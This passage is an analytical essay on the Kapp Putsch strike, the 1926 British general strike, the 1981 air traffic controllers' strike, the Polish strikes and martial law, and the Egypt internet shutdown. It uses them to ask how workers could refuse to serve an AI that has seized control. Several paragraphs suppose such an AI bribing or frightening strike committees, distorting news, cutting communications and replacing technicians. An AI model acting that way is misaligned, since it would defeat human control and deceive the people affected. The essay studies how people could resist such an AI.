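Historians disagree about how much of this the strike achieved. Czitrich-Stahl and Holze review the literature for a Marxist journal in *Die Einheit der Arbeiterbewegung rettete die junge Republik*. They report that West German scholarship long followed a 1967 book by Johannes Erger, who credited officials with defeating the coup by refusing and delaying, and judged the strike too weak to have done so alone. East German historians credited the Communist Party. Czitrich-Stahl and Holze doubt this, because the party had too few members and too little local organisation to have united so many people. They also suspect that Erger's view lasted partly because a story about loyal officials suited West Germany during the street protests of the 1960s.

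Other accounts credit the strike only in part. Brecht thinks three things contributed equally to the putsch's failure: the plotters had little support, workers resisted, and most state secretaries stayed loyal. He gives the state secretaries no more than equal credit, though he was an official himself and might be expected to think well of his colleagues. *Gene Sharp's account of Kapp Putsch, Germany (1920)*, an extract from *The Politics of Nonviolent Action*, quotes the historian Erich Eyck, who thought the strike and the senior officials' refusal were the main causes.

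The order of events helps to separate these explanations. Brecht refused on Saturday morning, before the strike began, so the stoppage can't explain his refusal, though he knew that the strike had been called. The strike probably does explain some of the officers' behaviour. Many commanders outside Berlin declared neither for nor against Kapp. One was General von Watter, who sympathised with the coup and commanded the military district that included the Ruhr, Germany's main coal and steel region. Rainer Pöppinghege argues in a regional study, summarised by Czitrich-Stahl and Holze, that the force of the strike and the workers' armed resistance kept Watter from openly joining the coup. According to the Global Nonviolent Action Database, the movement against the coup grew to include troops and police who had been neutral or on the rebels' side. The divisions among the officers were therefore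 partly an effect of the strike, rather than a wholly separate explanation.

Even if Erger is right that the strike would have failed alone, the officials might have failed without it. If the trains and telephones had kept working, Kapp might have used a few quiet weeks in office to find other ways to pay his soldiers, and more officials might have done what their colleagues in the east did. The strike made it impossible for him to govern in the meantime.

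The officials' refusal would be harder to repeat against an AI than the workers' strike. Kapp needed clerks to draft his orders and bankers to release his money, but a capable AI could do most of that work itself. If Erger is right about 1920, a strike by power workers and technicians against such an AI would lack the help from officials that made the German strike strong enough to succeed.

### What the strikers got

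Kapp's resignation did not end the strike. On 18 March the ADGB, the white-collar federation and the civil servants' federation agreed to continue it until the government had removed the conditions that made the coup possible. The ADGB and its allies drew up nine demands, including public ownership of key industries, the expropriation of large landowners, a purge of reactionaries from public administration, and a decisive say for themselves in forming governments and writing economic and social laws.

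The coalition that had beaten Kapp did not agree on this programme. The Christian unions regarded it as political blackmail and refused to support it. There was talk of a workers' government under Legien, but the Social Democrats and the Independents disagreed too much, and Legien didn't want to be chancellor. The unions settled for a promise that the government would take their demands into account while respecting the rights of parliament. Work resumed on 23 March.

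According to Schneider, the government broke its most important promises, including those on the unions' role in forming governments, public ownership and punishing the rebels. The unions did get rid of Noske, but his successor gave command of the army to Hans von Seeckt, who had opposed using troops against the coup. The government disbanded the Ehrhardt Brigade in April and took most of its men into the regular army. *Kapp Putsch* (Körner, 2023) explains that prosecutors limited the treason case to three accomplices who were still in Berlin, to avoid a mass trial and calm the country. The court convicted only one of them, Traugott von Jagow, and gave him the minimum sentence of five years, citing his selfless love of country. The strikers' clearest gains were in Prussia, the largest German state, which dismissed 88 district administrators and six more senior officials for being willing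 to follow Kapp.

In the Ruhr, many workers had taken up arms against the coup, and some now fought on for the demands the unions had dropped. GHDI's *Die „Rote Ruhramee“ beim Gewehrappell in Dortmund* puts this "Red Ruhr Army" at about 50,000 armed members, mostly former front-line soldiers and supporters of the two left-wing parties, without a common political programme. The government sent in the regular army and some Freikorps, including units that had taken part in the coup. Pöppinghege's study gives a death toll of about 1,500. In early April, two weeks after sending everyone back to work, the organisations behind the strike were still calling on the government to honour the agreement and keep its troops out of the area south of the Ruhr river.

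The strikers could agree on getting rid of Kapp, and they could all see when he had gone. But some of them opposed the nine demands, and it was harder to see when these had been met, because such reforms take months or years to carry out. A strike that cuts off a city's water can last only days or weeks. Once the strikers were back at work, they could hold the government to its promises only if it believed they could all walk out again, which was doubtful after the Christian unions had left and the Ruhr had risen. People who stopped an AI and then returned to work in exchange for promises would have the same problem. They could enforce the promises only as long as they could all stop work again, and the AI could use the interval to become less dependent on them.

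### How typical was it?

The same labour movement did not strike when Hitler took power in 1933. Schneider attributes this to mass unemployment, a deep split between Social Democrats and Communists, unions weakened by years of crisis, and probably resignation in the face of an opponent who seemed too strong. The republic's enemies had also learned from the failure of the 1920 coup, and of Hitler's attempted coup in Munich in 1923, to rely less on open coups than on weakening the republic from inside through intimidation, murder and elections. Brecht adds that officials could refuse to obey Kapp and still be loyal because the constitutional president opposed him, whereas in 1933 the president himself appointed Hitler chancellor. Workers in 1933 therefore had no rival government to call a strike and no sudden, visible seizure of power by soldiers to react to. An AI that gained control gradually,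 through contracts and lawful appointments, would present workers with a situation more like 1933 than 1920.

Two cases from one country can't show how often mass refusal works. The best-known attempt to measure that is *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011) by Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan, which classifies 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 as mainly violent or mainly nonviolent. Each campaign aimed to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or secede. A campaign counted as a success if it reached its stated goal within a set period and had a discernible effect on the outcome. By that standard, 53% of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26% of the violent ones.

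The 53% covers marches, boycotts and sit-ins as well as strikes, so it is not the chance that a refusal to work would succeed. It also counts only movements that had already become sizeable campaigns. If everyone in a plant wanted to walk out but each waited for someone else to go first, the list would omit them rather than record a failure. The figure therefore describes what happens after people have at least partly solved the coordination problem, and the chance of success starting from private discontent must be lower. The German strikers also had an easier task than most, because they were defending a government that still existed against one that was a few days old, whereas most campaigns on the list confronted established rulers or occupiers.

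Charles Butcher, John Laidlaw Gray and Liesel Mitchell found in *Striking It Free?* (2018) that civil resistance campaigns were more likely to succeed when organised labour took part. As the German case suggests, this may be because unions can stop things a ruler needs and their members are used to acting together.

But the causation could also run the other way. Unions have legal status, funds and officials to lose, so their leaders may wait to join a movement until it looks likely to win. Or a third factor, such as an industrial economy or a government that tolerates organisation, might produce both strong unions and successful movements. Statistical controls can account for factors that researchers can measure, but not for a union leader's private guess about who will win.

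In Germany the two main union federations backed the strike on the first afternoon, when Kapp held the capital, the generals had refused to defend the government and the cabinet was fleeing. They can hardly have been joining a movement that looked certain to win. The civil servants' federation may have been, since it joined on 16 March, the day before the coup collapsed. A dataset that recorded only whether unions took part, and not when, would treat the two decisions alike. Unions' tendency to join campaigns that already look likely to win probably explains some of the advantage of campaigns with union support, but the German case is good evidence that it doesn't explain all of it.

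Nonviolent campaigns have succeeded less often since Chenoweth and Stephan's data end. In *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020), Chenoweth reported that they succeeded about 65% of the time in the 1990s but less than 34% of the time after 2010. Violent campaigns did worse, at about 8%. Governments have learned to outlast and divide protest movements, and the movements have changed too. Campaigns in the 1990s drew an average of 2.7% of the population at their peak, compared with 1.3% for those since 2010. Chenoweth also thinks that recent movements have relied too much on street demonstrations and too little on general strikes and other forms of mass non-cooperation, so the lower success rate is weak evidence that strikes have stopped working. If the figure of 12 million is right, about a fifth of Germany's population went on strike in 1920, roughly 15 times the average peak share for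 campaigns since 2010.

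## The British general strike of 1926

In May 1926 more than 1.5 million British workers stopped work in support of the country's coal miners. Almost all the striking railwaymen were still out nine days later, when the union leaders called the strike off without having won anything. Unlike the German strikers of 1920, who faced rebels who had been in office for a few hours, the British strikers faced an elected government that had prepared for months, kept the loyalty of its officials and soldiers, and received mostly favorable news coverage.

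### Nine months' notice

Mine owners wanted lower wages and a longer working day. The Miners' Federation refused both, and the Trades Union Congress (TUC), to which most British unions belonged, supported it. In July 1925 Stanley Baldwin's Conservative government avoided a stoppage by subsidising the coal industry for nine months while a royal commission studied it. Winston Churchill, then chancellor of the exchequer, later said that ministers had postponed the crisis hoping to avert it or, failing that, to cope with it when it came. The anarchist pamphlet *The British General Strike* quotes the remark as evidence that the government, unlike the unions, used the delay to prepare.

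Planning began before the subsidy. According to Cliff and Gluckstein's socialist history *Marxism & Trade Union Struggle*, the Conservative politician J.C.C. Davidson began designing a secret organisation in May 1923 to supply essential services during a general strike. When a Labour government took office the next year, Davidson urged the minister who inherited the plans to keep them from his own colleagues. By 1926 the government had road commissioners and local haulage committees ready to run emergency transport. It could also call on the Organisation for the Maintenance of Supplies (OMS), an independent body that enrolled volunteers. Cliff and Gluckstein also record that, at the start of the strike, officials reported enough wheat and flour for two to three weeks, or at most six counting what was on farms. The officials expected no general shortage of meat.

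The TUC had made few plans of its own. According to Railway Wonders of the World's *Railways and the General Strike*, the TUC's leaders had never taken the idea of a general strike seriously and were nervous about leading one. They were still negotiating on 2 May, after the owners had locked out more than a million miners. That night printers at the *Daily Mail* refused to print an editorial condemning the strike, and the cabinet broke off the talks. The strike began a minute before midnight on 3 May.

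Under the Emergency Powers Act, the police could arrest people for distributing material they judged seditious. The cabinet let the home secretary recruit up to 50,000 special constables in London and agreed to use the army to protect the docks. Police made more than 5,000 arrests for violence and sedition during the strike.

The government also tried to reduce what workers would lose by not striking. According to the University of Warwick's *General Strike Day 5*, Baldwin promised on 8 May that the state would ensure, by legislation if necessary, that nobody who stayed at work or returned to it lost union benefits or a pension. He was offering to remove one of the unions' selective incentives for striking.

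### What the volunteers could do

The TUC called out workers in transport, printing, iron and steel, building, electricity and gas. It told those who distributed food or provided health and sanitary services to stay at work. The National Archives' *The General Strike* puts the number of strikers at over 1.5 million. The University of Warwick's *General Strike Day 1* reports that people at the time believed 3.5 million were out, a figure that looks too high even if it includes the locked-out miners.

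The railways came close to a complete stop. On the London, Midland and Scottish, one of the four big companies, 207 of more than 15,000 engine drivers reported for work on the first day, along with 62 of 14,000 firemen, who stoked the engines. The company ran 3.8% of its normal passenger services on 5 May and 12.2% on 11 May. Its freight services rose from 1% to 3% of normal. The Great Western and the Southern did better, but reached only about a fifth of normal passenger traffic by the end of the strike.

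Volunteers, many of them students and former officers, could not easily replace these men. An engine driver had to read complex signals, find his way through a complicated layout of points and keep up steam on a gradient. Some volunteers who took a wrong turning reversed and tried again. On 10 May accidents involving trains with volunteer drivers killed four people at Edinburgh and Bishop's Stortford, according to the University of Warwick's *General Strike Day 7*. Staff who stayed at work were also under strain. The University of Portsmouth's *The General Strike and railway safety* describes an accident in which a wagon ran over the leg of a man who had been on duty for more than 20 hours.

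Few volunteers wanted to do maintenance. One who spent a day shovelling stone between the rails recalled that his whole group was too blistered to come back the next morning. Nine days of neglect did little harm, though a few more weeks might have. A strike by an AI's repair crews would likewise be slow to take effect.

Driving a lorry or a bus was much easier, and Britain had plenty of people who could do it. The TUC had assumed that stopping the railways would paralyse the country. *Railway Wonders of the World* calls motor transport the government's most decisive weapon, and a car manufacturer told the *Daily Mail* that half a million capable drivers had made a serious transport strike impossible. According to the National Archives, many volunteers were unfit for heavy manual labour, so most of them ended up driving or working in power stations. Navy sailors also helped keep the power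 supply going.

The government made a show of moving food, but the amounts were small. On 8 May lorries carried flour from the London docks to Hyde Park with an escort of 16 armoured cars, cavalry and mounted police. According to Left Horizons' *General Strike paper "The British Worker"*, the unions' newspaper reported that a meat convoy had moved about 150 tons, when dockers normally handled thousands of tons a day. The unions had reason to play down the convoy, but a few convoys could not move as much as a working port.

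The government's substitutes only had to make the country's stocks last longer than the unions' money, which was far easier than replacing 1.5 million strikers. The unions were paying their striking members and soon ran short of funds. The TUC also kept food workers at their jobs, which spared the public the worst hardship. This was humane and probably avoided a good deal of anger, but it gave the government more time.

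### Two newspapers and the BBC

The TUC called out the printers because it wanted control over propaganda. It stopped friendly newspapers as well as hostile ones, expecting to become the only source of news about its case. According to Wood's *The Battle of the Bulletins*, this went wrong because many newspapers found enough strikebreakers to produce short bulletins, on office duplicating machines if they couldn't use the big presses, and because the government started its own newspaper.

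The *British Gazette* appeared on 5 May with Churchill as editor. It presented the strike as both an attack on the constitution and a failure. O'Halloran and Graves (2026), in *The General Strike at 100*, quote a headline from the second issue announcing the gradual return of railway services and good supplies of fuel and food. The paper repeatedly told readers to believe nothing until they saw it in its pages. It eventually claimed a circulation of more than 2 million, though the transport strike made it hard to distribute outside London. A striker in St Helens, in Lancashire, remembered that people there treated the occasional copy as a curiosity.

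The TUC replied the same day with the *British Worker*. Before the presses could start, police surrounded the building and demanded copies for the City of London's police commissioner to approve. Labour politicians appealed to Baldwin, and the paper came out several hours late. The government then cut off its supply of newsprint, so from 7 May it had four pages instead of eight. Its claimed circulation still reached 1 million by the end of the strike. Wood thinks the TUC learned from the raid how quickly the government could shut down any paper that wasn't moderate. The *British Worker* kept to calm instructions and rarely printed what the miners' leaders had to say, even though the strike was for the miners.

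The BBC, then a private company, could reach places that neither newspaper could, since about one household in five had a licence by the end of 1926. It broadcast Baldwin's speech to the nation, statements by the home secretary, and appeals for volunteers and special constables. It refused to let Ramsay MacDonald, the Labour leader, broadcast a statement and gave trade unionists no comparable airtime. On 7 May it declined to broadcast a settlement proposal from the Archbishop of Canterbury. The *British Gazette* also left the proposal out, but *The Times* and the *British Worker* printed it.

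Churchill wanted the government to take over the BBC, but John Reith, who ran it, kept it nominally independent. *Immovable object, irresistible force* presents Reith as a committed defender of public broadcasting against Churchill. openDemocracy's *General Strike to Corbyn* (2016) argues that the BBC failed its first test of independence dismally. Both accounts can be true, since Reith could prevent a takeover by giving the government little reason to want one. He wrote in his diary that the government knew it could trust the BBC "not to be really impartial" (quoted in Lindsay, 2026).

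Lindsay's blog post also accuses the BBC of reporting that railwaymen were drifting back to work when 97% were still out, and of ignoring corrections that strikers sent by telegram. It says some strikers began calling the BBC the "British Falsehood Company". A partisan blog is weak evidence for what the BBC broadcast, but its strike figures are credible. Cliff and Gluckstein report that between 96.7% and 99.3% of engine crews at each of the four big railway companies were on strike on the last day. Fewer signalmen were out, between 82% and 92%.

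The *British Gazette* could mislead without printing anything false. On 8 May it reported that nearly 3,000 trains had run the day before, but didn't mention that this was less than a tenth of the usual number. A railwayman knew whether his own depot was empty, but he couldn't check the national total.

### News that everyone knows is biased

Strikers knew that the *British Gazette* sided with the government, but they may not have been able to fully discount what it printed. *Information Manipulation, Coordination, and Regime Change* (Edmond, 2013) shows why with a mathematical model. In the model, citizens can overthrow a regime if enough of them take part, but they don't know exactly how strong it is. The regime can use resources to distort the information they receive so that it looks stronger. Citizens know it can do this, but they don't know how much it has exaggerated, because that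 depends on its true strength, which is what they are trying to find out.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose a government is equally likely to be weak, middling or strong, and that beating it would take 20%, 50% or 80% of workers. Workers will strike if they expect 60% or fewer to be enough, so they would strike against a middling government that was honest. But a middling government uses resources to look strong, while a weak one doesn't have enough to do so. When workers see signs of strength, they know the government is either middling or strong, with equal chances. Their best estimate is that they need 65%, so they stay at work. They have reasoned correctly, but the middling government survives. Discounting every apparent 80% to 50% wouldn't help, because they would then also strike against strong governments and lose.

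In Edmond's model, each citizen receives a slightly different report and must guess how many others have seen encouraging ones. An earlier draft (Edmond 2007) describes the regime as exploiting these differences in belief, even though every citizen is perfectly rational.

In the model, manipulation makes the regime harder to overthrow if the number of reports stays fixed and each is precise enough. Precision helps the regime because everyone receives nearly the same report, though one might expect it to help citizens. The regime then needs to shift that report only slightly past the point at which people give up, and nearly all of them do so together. If the reports varied widely, many people would still see something that encouraged them.

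Adding more sources of information has the opposite effect. The regime has to spend resources distorting each one, so it becomes easier to overthrow, unless distorting many sources takes only slightly more resources than distorting a few.

The TUC closed even the friendly newspapers, which left the government with fewer sources to worry about. Controlling newsprint also offered an economy of scale, because one measure could restrict every publication that needed paper. The *British Gazette*'s reports of running trains and full larders fit the model because they made the government look better able to hold out.

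The railwaymen stayed out anyway. They could see who was missing from their own depots, and the TUC printed telegrams from strike committees around the country. Edmond's result depends on citizens having no such way to check distorted reports. The strike also lasted only nine days, which left little time for doubts to build up. So the strike is some evidence that biased news has little effect on workers who can check it, but poor evidence about workers who can't, such as technicians in dozens of countries who learn about each other only through channels an AI controls.

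The news may have had more effect on people who weren't on strike. The TUC later concluded that closing the press had intensified feeling against it. But nobody seems to have measured how much public opinion changed, and the government's supporters would have disliked a general strike without any persuasion from Churchill.

### The miners and their allies

The miners would not accept lower wages, but the TUC's General Council, which ran the strike, wanted a compromise. J.H. Thomas, a Council member and the leader of the National Union of Railwaymen, wanted one most. Before the strike, he told union delegates that he had begged and pleaded for peace. His members and most of the other strikers were risking their jobs over the miners' pay. Railway leaders also knew that many of their men would be easier to replace than miners.

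On 7 May Sir Herbert Samuel, who had chaired the royal commission on coal, began private talks with the TUC. Nobody told the miners about the talks, according to the University of Warwick's *General Strike Day 4*. Two days later the TUC showed the miners' leaders a draft settlement, which the government had not authorised. The miners' leaders rejected it because it included wage cuts, and rejected it again on 10 May.

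The General Council went ahead without the miners and told Baldwin at 12.20 pm on 12 May that the strike was over, unconditionally, and the BBC announced the news in its one o'clock bulletin, as the University of Warwick's *General Strike Day 9* records. The government's newspaper had spent the past week trying to persuade strikers that they were losing. That evening the strikers' own newspaper, the *British Worker*, misled them about the outcome by reporting that the General Council was satisfied the miners would now get a fair deal, when Baldwin had agreed to no such thing.

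Cliff and Gluckstein blame the union leaders for keeping the strike too passive, whereas Railway Wonders of the World says volunteer drivers made its failure inevitable. The strike ended too soon to show which view is right. Freight trains were still at about 3% of normal, and neglected track would have become dangerous in time, but road transport was improving and the unions were running out of money. The miners held out until November, when hardship forced them back to longer hours and lower pay. Their defeat suggests that endurance alone would not have been enough, though they were striking without their allies by then.

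The railway figures show that the strike did not collapse because its members lost heart. A central body had assured workers that others would stop when they did. The same body could send everyone back by telegram, and a worker who ignored it would have been striking without knowing who else was. People who organised a refusal to work for an AI through a central committee would gain the same assurance and run the same risk. The AI could concentrate on persuading, frightening or paying a few dozen committee members instead of millions of workers, or on offering terms that suited only some of the strikers.

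### Taken back, or replaced

Baldwin asked employers and workers to put aside malice, but many employers used the confusion to keep unions out and get rid of people they considered troublemakers. In the TUC's archives, Wood found lists of printers with notes such as "employment refused". The railway companies agreed to take strikers back only as work became available. They made the unions admit that calling the strike had been wrongful, and kept the right to sue for damages. By October, about 45,000 railwaymen still had not got their jobs back.

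In 1927 Parliament passed the Trade Disputes and Trade Unions Act, which banned sympathetic strikes and any strike that put pressure on the government. The act would have made the railwaymen's 1926 strike in support of the miners illegal. It therefore made another general strike riskier for the same groups whose support had made the 1926 strike general. An AI that controlled contracts or hiring could likewise make it harder for people to organise a second refusal to work after the first had failed.

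The railways needed most of their strikers back, which limited how many they could punish. American air traffic controllers had no such protection in 1981. They seemed to have leverage, because airliners can't safely use busy airports without them and a new controller takes years to train. On 3 August about 13,000 of them, roughly three-quarters of the workforce, went on strike for higher pay and a shorter week, although the law forbade federal employees to strike. President Ronald Reagan gave them 48 hours to return, then dismissed the more than 11,000 who had not.

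The controllers' employer, the Federal Aviation Administration, had prepared for a strike. It staffed the control rooms with supervisors, military controllers and the staff who had stayed at work, and limited flights at the busiest airports to a number they could handle. Airlines flew roughly half their normal schedule at first and around three-quarters within a few weeks. Rebuilding the workforce took about a decade, and the system was short of experienced staff for much of that time.

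The controllers' skills were scarce, but the government could put up with fewer flights for longer than the strikers could go without pay, and the workforce was small enough for the government to dismiss almost all of it. A few hundred technicians who stopped work at an AI's data centres would have to consider both how hard they were to replace and how much computing the AI could do without while it trained their replacements.

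## Polish strikes and martial law, 1980–1981

Poland's communist government cut strikers' telephone lines twice in 16 months. In August 1980 it cut off the Baltic coast, and the strike there kept growing until the government agreed to an independent trade union. In December 1981 it cut off the whole country, arrested the union's leaders and sent soldiers into the factories, and the strikes that followed ended within about two weeks. Because most of the workers were the same people, the two cases offer a rare comparison of a workforce with and without the means to communicate, though other conditions had also changed.

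### A shipyard without telephones

The strike began on 14 August 1980 at the Lenin Shipyard in Gdańsk, after management sacked Anna Walentynowicz, an activist in an unofficial union. According to the European Solidarity Centre, leaflets passed from hand to hand as the early shift arrived, so everyone knew what the protest was about before reaching their stations. By the next day, public transport and many other workplaces in the area had stopped too.

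At midday on 15 August the authorities cut telephone and telex lines between the coast and the rest of Poland. In *Spring in Summer*, a day-by-day history of the strikes, Harris (2015) thinks they mainly wanted to separate the strikers from KOR, an opposition group in Warsaw. Jacek Kuroń, a KOR leader, had been taking reports by telephone and passing them to foreign journalists. The authorities left his line connected but cut off any call that turned to the strikes, so he borrowed his neighbours' telephones. Activists then set up a relay of people to carry news out of the blocked area and ring Warsaw from public telephones. Holidaymakers going home by train also saw the strike.

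Polish television at first ignored the strikes and then mentioned "breaks in work". News from the strikers reached the rest of the country through the West. Foreign journalists drew on the strikers' bulletins, and Radio Free Europe, an American-funded station, broadcast the reports back to Poland in Polish. The government jammed the station, but people could still hear it. The prime minister complained to the Politburo, the party's ruling committee, that the station and gossip were undermining official coverage.

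The strike nearly ended on 16 August, for reasons that had little to do with the telephone cut. The shipyard's director, Klemens Gniech, offered a rise of 1,500 złoty a month, the strike delegates voted to accept, and their leader, an electrician called Lech Wałęsa, declared the strike over. Henryka Krzywonos, who represented the transport workers, shouted, "Buses can't face tanks!" Workers at smaller enterprises had been relying on the shipyard to protect them.

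Management switched off the shipyard's loudspeakers as soon as the talks ended, so activists who wanted to continue the strike had to persuade workers in person as they left. Gniech announced by megaphone that anyone still in the yard after 8 pm would lose the pay rise, a selective incentive to go home. Enough people stayed to keep the strike going, though fewer than at any time since its first day. One organiser later admitted that force would have ended the strike that evening.

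That night about 50 people, including delegates from more than 20 striking enterprises, founded the Inter-Enterprise Strike Committee (MKS in Polish). Couriers went to other workplaces to tell them the strike was still on. This was necessary because the director of a large shipyard in nearby Gdynia had broadcast that the Lenin Shipyard had settled. By 23 August the MKS represented 370 enterprises.

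The strike committee (MKS) made it harder for the government to make separate deals with groups of workers. The government tried this on 19 August, when a deputy prime minister bypassed the MKS and offered generous terms to representatives of several companies. Those talks failed the next day, according to the National Centre for Culture's *Strike!* (2013), and the government replaced the deputy prime minister with a colleague who agreed to meet the MKS.

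### Why the strikers wanted their lines back

The MKS would not negotiate properly until the government restored the telephones. When the first talks opened on the evening of 23 August, the line to Szczecin, the other main strike centre, was working again but the line to Warsaw was not. A party official explained that a hurricane had demolished the capital's telephone exchange. The shipyard's nurse, Alina Pieńkowska, pointed out that the line had failed a week earlier, when nobody had said anything about a hurricane. Andrzej Gwiazda, another member of the committee, added that disconnecting a modern exchange really just meant issuing an instruction. (There had been high winds in Warsaw, and the American embassy noticed fallen trees.)

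The talks then stopped for three days over the disconnected telephone lines and the arrests of people who had helped the strikers. The committee needed the lines to learn what was happening elsewhere and to tell other strikers what the government was offering. The demand to restore them was also a quick test of good faith, because the government could reconnect Warsaw in an afternoon but would need months to keep promises about censorship or union law.

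Loudspeakers carried the talks to delegates in the main hall, workers in the yard and the crowd outside the gates. Everyone heard the same offer at the same time and knew that the others had heard it, so a settlement behind the strikers' backs, like the one that ended the British strike of 1926, would have been very difficult. But broadcasting could also reveal disagreement. On 16 August Gniech had insisted that each department announce its decision over the loudspeakers, and the workers learned that some of their colleagues would take his offer.

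On 24 August 1980, delegates from Szczecin reached Gdańsk. The two cities' strike committees agreed that neither would end its strike without free trade unions and a guarantee of safety for the strikers. This protected each city from the other settling for less, as long as both kept their word, and both did. Szczecin signed its agreement on 30 August, and Gdańsk signed a better one the next day.

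The National Centre for Culture reports that about 700,000 people at 750 companies went on strike that August. When the Interior Ministry proposed using force on 26 August, the Politburo refused because the strikes were so widespread. According to Harris, it also held back because Poland was deep in debt and negotiating new loans from Western banks, the party leadership was divided, and nobody wanted to repeat December 1970, when soldiers had shot workers on the coast. The strikers who withstood the telephone cut were therefore facing a government that had decided not to use force.

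On 17 September strike committees from across the country founded Solidarity, the Soviet bloc's first trade union independent of the government. It had almost ten million members about a year later. On 27 March 1981 between 12 and 14 million people joined a four-hour national strike after police beat up union activists in the city of Bydgoszcz.

### The night of 12 December 1981

By the end of 1981 General Wojciech Jaruzelski led both the party and the government, and Solidarity's leaders had warned that they would call a general strike in response to emergency powers. The union had members in almost every large workplace, but its offices kept in touch mainly by telephone and telex, over a state-owned network.

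At about 10:30 p.m. on Saturday 12 December, police and soldiers began taking over telephone exchanges and broadcasting buildings. By midnight telephones had stopped working across the country. Most of Solidarity's national leaders had spent the day at a meeting in Gdańsk, so the police found many of them together in their hotels. Around midnight police elsewhere began detaining people on lists drawn up in advance. They held about 3,000 people by morning, including Wałęsa, and about 10,000 over the following year.

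The Council of State, which had the formal power to declare martial law, met to approve it at about one in the morning, after the arrests had begun. Jaruzelski announced it on the radio at six. The new rules banned strikes and most public gatherings, suspended the unions, imposed a curfew from 10 pm to 6 am, and required people to get a permit before leaving their town. The government had deployed about 80,000 soldiers, 30,000 police and 1,750 tanks.

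The government also militarised mines, railways, ports, power stations and other important enterprises. Their employees came under military discipline, so refusing to work meant disobeying an order, and a court could send a striker to prison for years. In the worked example of a worker deciding whether to join a strike, this much larger penalty means she needs to be much surer that others will join. That same night, the government also made it harder for workers to know whether others would join.

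The timing also helped the government. When it cut the phone lines in August 1980, the shipyard workers were already inside the yard and could see one another. In December 1981 most people were at home in bed. They woke on Sunday to find everyone's telephone dead and General Jaruzelski on the radio, so they knew something serious had happened, but they didn't know what their colleagues would do about it. Many had no chance to find out until the Monday shift.

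### Strikes that could not join up

Workers at roughly 200 enterprises still went on strike, a small fraction of the number that had stopped work in March. Many of the 200 were shipyards, steelworks and coal mines, where large numbers of people worked together and knew each other well.

The authorities dealt with the strikes separately. Soldiers would surround a plant, cut it off from its neighbours and tell the people inside to leave, and riot police went in if they refused. The authorities used force at about 40 enterprises. At the Lenin Shipyard a tank broke through the gate on 16 December. The same day, soldiers and police attacked the Wujek coal mine in Katowice, where the miners were demanding the release of their union leader. Police shot nine miners dead. The last strike was at the Piast mine, where about a thousand men stayed underground over Christmas and came up on 28 December.

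Isolation mattered because the authorities had a limited number of riot police. They could concentrate the police on a few plants at a time, but would have struggled if thousands of enterprises had stopped work on the same morning. The strikers had no way to coordinate a simultaneous strike, or to show each other that one was happening.

It is harder to say how much of the collapse the telephone cut caused. Unlike in August 1980, the government had also removed the organisers, militarised the workplaces and shown that it would kill people. Poles had lived through another 16 months of shortages, it was winter, and some had grown tired of strikes. A failed strike the following year suggests that these other causes were strong. By November 1982 Solidarity's surviving leaders had an underground press and a network of couriers, and they called a national eight-hour strike after parliament dissolved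 the union. Few people joined it. Workers knew about the call and could assume that their colleagues did too, so ignorance of the plan can't have been the main problem. They may have thought that the strike would fail and that they would go to prison or lose their jobs.

The underground was able to keep an organisation going. Several regional leaders who had escaped arrest on the first night formed a committee in April 1982 to coordinate resistance. Activists printed newspapers, collected dues and received money from abroad. The government itself counted demonstrations in 66 cities on 31 August 1982, the second anniversary of the Gdańsk agreement.

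In 1988 new strikes broke out, many led by workers too young to have had much part in 1980. KARTA, a Polish history centre, argues that by then the threat of a strike was enough to bring about a compromise. Solidarity's leaders were still there to negotiate, and their talks with the government from February to April 1989 led to partly free elections in June and a prime minister from Solidarity by the end of the summer. But the economy was failing and the Soviet Union was no longer likely to intervene, so the underground's survival had more effect on who negotiated for the opposition than on whether the government had to negotiate. Polish workers were still able to strike seven years after martial law began, but an AI that broke up a refusal to work might replace people before they could try again.

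### When a blackout spreads protest

Egypt is the usual counterexample to the claim that cutting communications stops collective action. Early on 28 January 2011, after three days of protest, President Hosni Mubarak's government shut down the internet and mobile telephone networks. In *Decentralization of Revolutionary Unrest*, Hassanpour (2017) treats the shutdown as a natural experiment, comparing where people protested before and after it. Until then, the protests in Cairo had stayed around Tahrir Square. That day they broke out all over the city, and by 6 pm protesters had overwhelmed the police and the government had called in the army. Mubarak resigned two weeks later.

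Hassanpour gave three reasons in an earlier version of the study, quoted by Poynter (2011). The blackout drew in people who had taken no interest in politics, it forced people to meet in the street to find out what was happening, and it broke one large protest into many smaller ones that used whatever means of communication they had. Gerbaudo (2013), in *The 'Kill Switch' as 'Suicide Switch'*, likewise argues that the blackout helped to mobilise people.

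Hassanpour also uses a mathematical model, which Slee (2011) describes as an extension of Granovetter's, with thresholds that depend on a person's neighbours in a network. Removing links from such a network can spread protest. In an invented example, a woman will join if 30% of the people she hears from have joined. She follows 100 people online and ten have gone out, so she stays in. When the network goes down, she knows only about the ten other households on her staircase. Four of them have gone out, which is 40%, so she joins. On the next staircase nobody has gone out, so nobody joins. The blackout has started protests in some places and prevented them in others.

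Part of what happened in Cairo has a simpler explanation. The 28th was a Friday, and activists had already called for a large protest after midday prayers, when crowds would be leaving mosques all over the city. The protests would probably have spread to some extent even with the internet working. It isn't possible to separate the effect of the shutdown from that of the planned protest using one day in one country, with no comparable city that stayed online.

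Even if Hassanpour is right, scattered action suits a street protest better than a strike. The Egyptian police faced more small protests than they could handle at once. Poland's strikes of December 1981 were also scattered, but there were too few of them, and they stayed in fixed places that soldiers could surround. A power grid can also keep running when crews at a third of its plants walk out and crews at the other plants don't know about it. Egypt's strikes spread mainly in the last days before Mubarak fell, after the government restored the internet.

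India offers many more cases. In *Of Blackouts and Bandhs*, Rydzak (2019) notes that Indian state governments had carried out about half of the world's known shutdowns, and that protests in India vary widely in how organised they are. (A *bandh* is an Indian general strike in which shops and transport also close.) He uses this variety to examine statistically how shutdowns relate to different kinds of collective action. A later paper, *Disconnecting Dissent*, reports that he found shutdowns were correlated with more protests and riots. The Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital-rights group, adds that he found a stronger link with violent than with nonviolent action.

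Officials order shutdowns when they expect trouble, so some of this correlation would exist even if shutdowns had no effect. The difference between violent and nonviolent action is more informative, though officials may also be quicker to order a shutdown when they expect a riot. People can start a riot with whoever is nearby, while workers in a disciplined strike depend on thousands of others they can't see. If shutdowns do shift protest from strikes to riots, they weaken the kind of action that workers refusing to serve an AI would need, without reducing total unrest.

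Groups that are already in one place seem to cope best when communications are cut. Officials repeatedly cut the internet around Delhi during the farmers' protest of 2020–21, which *Digital Barricades and Blackouts* (Madapathi, 2024) studies through interviews. The farmers lived together in camps on the main roads into the city and stayed until the government repealed the laws they opposed. The shipyard workers of 1980 also had the advantage of already being together.

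### Total cuts and selective ones

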